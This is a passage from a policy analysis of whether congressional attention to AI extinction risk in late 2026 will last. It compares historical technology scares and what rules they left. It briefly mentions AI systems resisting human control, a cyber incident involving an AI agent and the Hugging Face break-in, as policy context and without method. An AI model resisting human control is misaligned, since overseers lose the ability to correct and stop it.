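Counting all AI hearings would hide a decline in attention to extinction. Searching for alarming words would not solve the problem, because they can also appear in arguments that the country should move faster on AI. For example, a search for "existential threat" would find a 2025 hearing whose message the National Law Review summed up as "innovate or face an existential threat".

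Measures of public attention don't show a clear cycle either. Few people searched for "AI extinction" even in 2023, and concern in YouGov's polls dipped in 2024 but stayed well above half its 2023 level.

Mentions of AI risk in company reports, by contrast, have not shown the decline that Downs described. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that 4.8% of company annual reports mentioned an AI risk in 2022, 9.8% in 2023 and 41.2% in 2025. Partial figures for 2026 suggest a further rise. However, these reports mostly concern risks to a business, and companies may leave a warning in place once their lawyers have added it.

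The record for late 2026 is short. Besides the private meetings and Hawley's hearing in September, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee issued a statement on September 15 after a briefing on a cyber incident involving an AI agent, according to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* page. No hearing like Hawley's is known from October or November, and the next on a similar subject was planned for December 10.

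Congress held fewer hearings on AI extinction risk after September. But members were away campaigning for much of that time, and hearings on most subjects would have become rarer too, so AI's share of all hearings would be a fairer measure than the number. Lawmakers also kept writing AI bills into early December. Public attention may have peaked, but work in Congress had not clearly slowed. The first half of 2027 should be easier to interpret because committees will be back on a normal schedule.

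### What makes attention last?

Of the conditions that keep Congress's attention on a risk, repeated events have the strongest support. Birkland's later work and the research on policy windows both found that governments learn more from accumulated experience than from one disaster. Several AI incidents occurred in 2026, and more seem likely as companies give agents more access to computer systems. If companies contain their agents better, attention could fade even though the longer-term danger remains.

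An organized constituency can keep Congress's attention on a risk between disasters. The MIT slides compare congressional testimony on earthquakes and hurricanes. When no particular disaster was under discussion, earthquake witnesses mostly talked about the federal program for reducing earthquake hazards, while hurricane witnesses still mostly talked about relief. Preventing extinction needs the kind of support that earthquake safety has, because relief afterward would be impossible. AI safety has researchers, campaign groups and donors, but few victims who can speak from experience, and its opponents are also well organized.

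A committee that controls legislation on a subject will return to it after press coverage ends. The strongest example is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it had exclusive control of nuclear legislation and a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed" by the agency it oversaw. But a committee with that much control can also keep critics out, which is how Baumgartner and Jones explain many long periods without change. No committee has this kind of control over AI, and a select committee that could only investigate and recommend wouldn't have it either.

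The last condition is that a solution is ready when Congress has an opportunity to act. Congress had few detailed bills on frontier AI in 2023 but now has several, some with Republican support. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text within days of the new Congress starting.

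## What happened after earlier technology scares?

The thalidomide disaster, the dispute over recombinant DNA and the accident at Three Mile Island left safety rules that still matter today. The nuclear freeze campaign, the Year 2000 computer problem and social media got at least as much attention but led to few lasting federal rules. Across these six well-known technology scares, rules mostly lasted where an agency already had power over the technology. The amount of public fear doesn't explain the difference.

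### Thalidomide

In December 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began hearings on the drug industry, mainly because he thought patients were paying too much. His bill to lower prices and increase government control did not have enough support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*.

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries until it was banned in November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. By then it had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies.

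Thalidomide never reached American pharmacies because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. But companies could still give doctors unapproved drugs for trials, with little supervision. The manufacturer Richardson-Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. At least 207 patients were pregnant, and 17 of those women later reported deformed infants.

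Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962 to revive the bill, which he thought was losing momentum. Congress passed a revised version unanimously, according to the FDA, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10. Until then, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. Under the new law, a company first had to show that the drug worked. The law also tightened control over trials and made companies report harmful reactions.

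Congress dropped most of Kefauver's price measures from the final version of the 1962 drug law. The thalidomide scandal gave senators a reason to support safety rules but no new reason to support lower prices. It also helped pass a requirement that drug makers prove their drugs work, which had little to do with the disaster, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative. A scandal involving AI could likewise help a stalled bill pass without the parts its sponsor cares about most.

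The 1962 rules are still the basis of American drug approval, but that doesn't necessarily make them good. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls them an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that locked in animal testing. Thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, so tests on those animals would have missed the danger. This is a strong objection to one method of testing, but not to testing drugs before companies sell them.

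### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, which they called recombinant DNA, and raised the alarm about it themselves. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist feared that this could spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and Mertz dropped the experiment (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

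In 1974 a group led by Mertz's adviser, Paul Berg, asked scientists around the world to put off the riskiest experiments. More than 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how research could continue safely. They left thinking they had calmed the public, but newspapers that had paid little attention to the subject then ran a burst of scare headlines, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months after the meeting.

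The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most recombinant DNA research, published safety guidelines on June 23, 1976. They ranged from simple precautions for harmless organisms to airlocks and protective clothing for work with dangerous ones. On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on the research. After a second hearing on July 7, the council halted all recombinant DNA experiments in the city for six months. A board of nine citizens then spent five months questioning experts on both sides, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. *Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that the city's debate had a lasting effect because it treated the hazards of this research as a matter of urban public health rather than national research policy.

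Congress was much less decisive. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, count 14 different bills between late 1976 and the end of 1978, none of which became law. Some would have set up study commissions. Others would have required licenses and punished violations with fines or prison. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, members could not agree whether to regulate strictly, trust scientists or leave the matter to local governments.

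Preemption was part of that fight too. NIH staff drafted the first and most modest bill mainly to override local rules. Harvard, which had clashed with the city of Cambridge over its research, also lobbied hard for federal control, The Harvard Crimson reported. Researchers who had warned of the danger, or worked with people who had, still didn't want every city to make its own rules.

The guidelines worked without a law because scientists who ignored them could lose their NIH grants. NIH could also revise them easily. In January 1979 it relaxed the rules for *E. coli* after experiments had caused no known harm. The National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of research did not accidentally create a new epidemic disease. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the guidelines are still in force, although NIH released a draft replacement in August 2026.

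Reassuring evidence was only one reason interest in a law faded. Biologists and investors founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and by 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin. Spivak and colleagues suggest that these practical benefits may have outweighed the concerns. Yi finds that by the late 1970s, worries about safety were giving way to complaints about how regulation and patents affected research. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, even broke the safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

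### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. More than 100,000 people left the area. In polls by CBS News and The New York Times, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in April 1979.

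Congress held many hearings, and President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny. The commission concluded that the main problems were with people and organizations rather than equipment, and it criticized both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry. The House rejected a proposal to temporarily stop issuing construction permits.

As with recombinant DNA, the most important changes didn't have to wait for Congress. The NRC already licensed every reactor, so it could delay new operating licenses and require better training, control rooms and emergency plans. A 1980 law backed up the planning requirement. The industry also set up an institute to inspect its plants, because another accident at any of them could have ruined the rest.

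The accident exposed a real danger, but it released little radiation, and researchers have not established that it caused any deaths. Within about two years, Congress had mostly left reactor safety to the NRC. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl showed how much worse a reactor accident could be, though that reactor had a different design and no comparable containment building. Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima disaster brought attention back to reactor safety.

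Utilities were already canceling reactor orders before the accident at Three Mile Island because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. They eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. People often blame the accident for the long halt in American reactor construction, and they could easily make a similar mistake about AI. If companies built fewer data centers after a frightening incident, the real cause might be high costs or local opposition.

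### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent for fear of extinction from AI is the campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. President Reagan's military buildup and the breakdown of arms control made the idea popular. The journalist Jonathan Schell argued in his bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that nuclear war could end the human species.

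The nuclear freeze movement had far more organized support than AI safety has today. As many as a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that considered them that year. About 70% of Americans supported a freeze in polls, though support dropped sharply when pollsters raised the possibility of Soviet cheating.

The House rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. In May 1983 it approved a weaker version, 278 to 149, but the resolution was not binding and the Senate voted it down that October. A year later Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states. Many voters evidently supported both the freeze and Reagan, which can happen when people worry about an issue but give it little weight when they vote. The freeze campaign shrank quickly after that.

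The campaign may still have influenced policy. Congress limited some new weapons in the mid-1980s, and in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and lasted until 2019. Historians disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves, because Gorbachev's rise to power had also transformed Soviet policy.

There was no nuclear war, but the danger was real. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on the way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The public learned of this only in the 1990s, so neither the marchers nor their critics could take it into account.

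### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so computers might mistake 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s, many people feared that this "Y2K bug" would disrupt banks, power plants and air travel. The Senate set up a special committee in April 1998, with Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, as chair and Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, as vice chair.

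The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem couldn't approve legislation, but it held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters to companies and agencies. The committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) reports that these letters helped get top managers, rather than technical staff, to take responsibility for the problem. Bennett and Dodd also helped pass two laws, one protecting companies that shared information about the bug in good faith and the other discouraging lawsuits.

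Both laws reduced companies' liability, while Senator Hawley and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors want the opposite for AI. With less than two years left, Congress badly needed companies to tell each other about faults in old software. AI companies, however, are still choosing what to build, and protection from lawsuits could encourage them to take more risks.

Public fear of the Y2K bug declined before the deadline. Gallup (1999) found that the share of Americans expecting major problems fell from 34% in December 1998 to 7% a year later, while the share who had heard a great deal about the bug rose from 39% to 67%. People were still paying attention, since the share who planned to stockpile food and water, or already had, rose from 26% to 42%. They had probably heard that repairs were going well but saw little harm in buying extra supplies.

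Americans spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, and only minor failures occurred on January 1, 2000. The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary and closed on schedule on February 29. According to the Deseret News, Bennett wanted the White House to keep its Y2K command center open to deal with hackers and cyberterrorism.

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. He points out that Italy and other countries that had prepared far less also had few problems. One consulting firm had predicted that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, Quiggin argues that the best estimate for 2000 was zero.

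That argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Suppose a year like 1999 would produce three critical failures on average. If the failures were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The firm's figures would then imply five or six in 2000, and one failure in a power grid or an air traffic system could be very serious.

The committee thought other countries had so little trouble because they had made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, learned from American work and kept extra staff ready to run systems by hand. But it also reported that the predicted failure rate for chips built into equipment had dropped from 2–3% to 0.001%. At least one of the main fears had therefore been greatly exaggerated.

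Quiggin also explains why so few officials argued for doing less. An official who recommended waiting to see what broke would get little credit for saving money but plenty of blame if something important failed. If officials recommended checking everything and nothing went wrong, the checks seemed to have worked. Officials responsible for AI safety may face a similar incentive to be too cautious, whereas companies trying to release products before their competitors have a strong incentive to be less careful.

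### Social media

Social media has kept Congress's attention far longer than the Y2K bug did. In March 2018, news organizations reported that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Mark Zuckerberg testified before Congress the next month. In 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, leaked the company's internal research, including some on how Instagram affected teenagers. Congress has held dozens of hearings on social media since 2018.

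In Pew Research Center surveys, 51% of Americans wanted more regulation of large technology companies in both 2018 and 2024, though the figure varied in between. Broad bills on privacy and children's safety have repeatedly stalled.

Congress has passed narrower laws. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. A 2025 law required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a victim's request. In both cases, members of the two parties largely agreed on what the harm was. They disagree about social media as a whole, partly because they still dispute whether platforms remove too much content or too little. Free speech protections also limit what Congress can require.

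The loss of privacy and many cases of abuse were real, but researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health in general. The main lesson for AI is that even eight years of attention doesn't guarantee a broad law.

### How do the cases compare?

The table also includes two smaller scares, over human cloning and nanotechnology. Its estimates of how long attention lasted are rough and based on the main hearings, votes and campaigns.

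| Scare and trigger | Public opinion | Action in Congress | What remained | Main period of attention | Did the danger prove real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: birth defects abroad, 1961 | Shock and outrage in 1962 | Drug hearings from 1959; unanimous vote in 1962 | Proof that drugs work; stricter trials | About three years | Yes, thousands of injured babies |
| Recombinant DNA: scientists' own warnings, 1974–75 | Alarm in the press; opposition in some cities | Several hearings; at least 12 failed bills | NIH guidelines; some local and state rules | About four years | No known epidemic |
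| Nuclear power: Three Mile Island, 1979 | Support for new plants down from 69% to 46% | Many hearings; 1980 law on emergency plans | Stricter NRC rules; industry inspections | About two years, then revivals | Partly; a serious accident with little radiation released |
| Nuclear freeze: arms race, 1980 | About 70% in favor | Hearings; nonbinding House resolution in 1983 | No freeze; possible influence on later treaties | About four years | Yes, though no war occurred |
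| Y2K: fixed date, January 1, 2000 | 34% expected major problems in 1998, 7% in late 1999 | 35 hearings by a special committee; two laws on liability | Newer computer systems; the committee closed | 22 months | Disputed; only minor failures |
| Social media: Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | About half wanted more regulation | Dozens of hearings; a few narrow laws | Rules on particular harms; state laws | More than eight years so far | Partly; some harms are clear, others disputed |
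| Human cloning: Dolly the sheep, 1997 | About nine in ten opposed it | Hearings within weeks; bans failed | Limits on federal research money; state bans | About six years | No confirmed human clone |
| Nanotechnology: warnings about self-replicating machines, 2000 | Most people had heard little about it | Hearings and a research law in 2003 | A federal research program | About three years | No such machines; some concern about toxic particles |

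### Why did some scares leave lasting rules?

Rules lasted when an agency could withhold something that companies or scientists needed. Drug companies needed FDA approval, nuclear plants needed NRC licenses, and most biologists needed NIH grants. These agencies also had staff who could keep enforcing and revising the rules after reporters and members of Congress had turned to other issues.

Cloning fits this explanation fairly well. Congress never passed a general ban on cloning, but every year it renews a ban on federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, including cloned ones. Spivak and colleagues trace that restriction to a spending law passed in 1996, before anyone outside the laboratory knew about Dolly. It has lasted partly because Congress must pass spending bills, while a separate ban would have needed its own majority. As many as 17 states also passed their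 own bans on cloning.

Freeze campaigners could not use an agency in this way. They needed the president, the Senate and the Soviet government to agree, and a large march could not force any of them to. Social media companies don't need a federal license to operate. The Federal Trade Commission can punish companies for breaking privacy promises, as it did when it fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, but it has no general power to approve a platform's design before release.

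Agreement about the harm also mattered. Everyone wanted to prevent birth defects and reactor meltdowns, so the disputes were mainly about which rules to adopt. In 1962, it also helped that Kefauver's staff had already spent years working out the details of a bill. But having draft legislation wasn't enough in the case of recombinant DNA, because Congress had more than a dozen versions and could not choose among them.

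More fear and more hearings didn't reliably lead to more regulation. The nuclear freeze movement had the largest marches and probably the most frightening subject, but it produced no binding freeze. Thalidomide injured relatively few Americans, yet it permanently changed drug regulation. The Y2K committee held 35 hearings and left almost no continuing rules, but this was hardly a failure, since there was little left to regulate once programmers had fixed the dates.

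Lasting rules can also fail to address the fear that started the discussion. The debate over nanotechnology was partly about whether it could destroy the world, but the 2003 law mainly funded research and development, giving the technology's supporters a federal program. The law did call for a study of issues that included self-replicating machines. An AI bill that mostly funded research could likewise do little to address the fear of extinction.

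### How well do these cases fit AI?

The recombinant DNA scare began most like the AI warning, because some of the people developing the technology raised the alarm. But biologists could pause much more easily than AI companies can, because they belonged to a small community, depended mainly on public money and had few commercial rivals when they first agreed to wait. Even so, the agreement was fragile. By the time of the Asilomar conference, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 call for a pause, wanted to end it.

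The AI employees who signed the July 2026 letter didn't pause their own work. Their warnings make the danger more credible, as Berg's did, but companies could use their expertise to shape the rules in their own favor. Critics of Asilomar complained that the scientists had treated a broad ethical question as a technical one they could settle among themselves. Critics could make a similar complaint about the White House accord, which relies on companies to develop their own technology safely.

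AI developers also have much more money at stake. Genentech was tiny when Congress considered the DNA bills, whereas in October 2026 investors were discussing valuing Anthropic at nearly $2 trillion. The thalidomide case shows that Congress can regulate a rich industry after a scandal. But drug companies still escaped price controls, which suggests that an industry may avoid the measures that most threaten its profits. A limit on how fast AI companies can build stronger models would threaten their profits more than an incident-reporting rule would.

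Most AI research doesn't depend on government grants, so officials can't copy the NIH approach directly. But they have some power over AI companies through export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend two models in 2026. Those controls were written for national security and may be a poor tool for preventing people from losing control of AI, but the suspension shows that the government could restrict a model before Congress agreed on a new agency.

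Fast technical change makes flexible rules more attractive. NIH waited about two and a half years to relax its guidelines, and by then scientists had learned a good deal about the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. AI companies can release several new models in that time. Safety findings also carry over less well from one model to the next than from one *E. coli* experiment to the next, because the bacterium stays much the same while a new model may have new abilities. Congress could let an agency update its tests, but it would have to trust that agency to tighten the rules as well as relax them.

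The worst danger from AI is still in the future, as it was with recombinant DNA and nuclear war. The Hugging Face break-in was much closer to an ordinary cyberattack than to extinction. If a more damaging break-in prompted Congress to act, as thalidomide did with drugs, it might quickly pass a good cybersecurity law that did little about AI systems resisting human control. The bills already written to deal with loss of control would then matter a great deal, because members could add their provisions to the law while they had the votes.

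The Y2K problem had a fixed date, January 1, 2000, which made it hard for Congress to put off and easy to know when to stop working on it. AI has no such date. Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but that is a forecast about technology, and the danger wouldn't disappear on January 1, 2030. If nothing terrible had happened by then, many people might dismiss later warnings, even if AI systems had become more dangerous.

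### How far can we trust the comparison?

Six main cases are too few to prove why some scares led to lasting rules. Three did, and in all three an agency already had strong power over the technology. If some feature unrelated to the outcome appeared in exactly three of the six cases, there would be a one in 20 chance that they were the same three that led to lasting rules. But a researcher could easily consider ten such features. If the features were independent, the chance that at least one would match by luck is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

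The match also depends on how we choose and classify the cases. Someone could reasonably count the Federal Trade Commission as an agency with power over social media, or leave out Y2K because nobody wanted permanent rules. The explanation is still plausible because we can see how each agency enforced its rules, but the number of cases that fit it adds little support.

These scares are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. A scare that faded after one hearing would probably not be in the table, so the table makes it look as if scares usually get serious attention from Congress. It also leaves out dangers that caused too little alarm, such as asbestos and leaded gasoline, which companies sold for decades after doctors had reason to worry about them. People can seem too fearful if we look only at scares, and would seem too complacent if we looked only at neglected hazards.

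Another problem with using history to judge extinction risk is that nobody would be here to study a scare that had ended in extinction. We would therefore see a record of survival whether past generations had been safe or merely lucky. Petrov's false alarm suggests that luck played some part.

A danger that people prevented can also look like one that never existed. In a January 2024 YouGov poll, 68% of Americans aged 30 and over called Y2K an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources, while 14% called it a serious problem that people had managed effectively. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin doubted that anyone would ever settle the question. A software engineer replied that his team had found faults that could have disrupted medical testing for millions of patients.

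One way to tell whether precautions prevented a disaster or were unnecessary is to compare places that prepared with places that didn't. For Y2K, the experience of Italy, which prepared less, is decent evidence that the United States did more than it needed to. For recombinant DNA, scientists relaxed the rules and still saw no epidemic, which suggests that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Neither test would work well for extinction from AI. Extinction would affect every country, so none could serve as the unprepared comparison, and relaxing the safeguards to see what happened could be fatal if the warnings were right.
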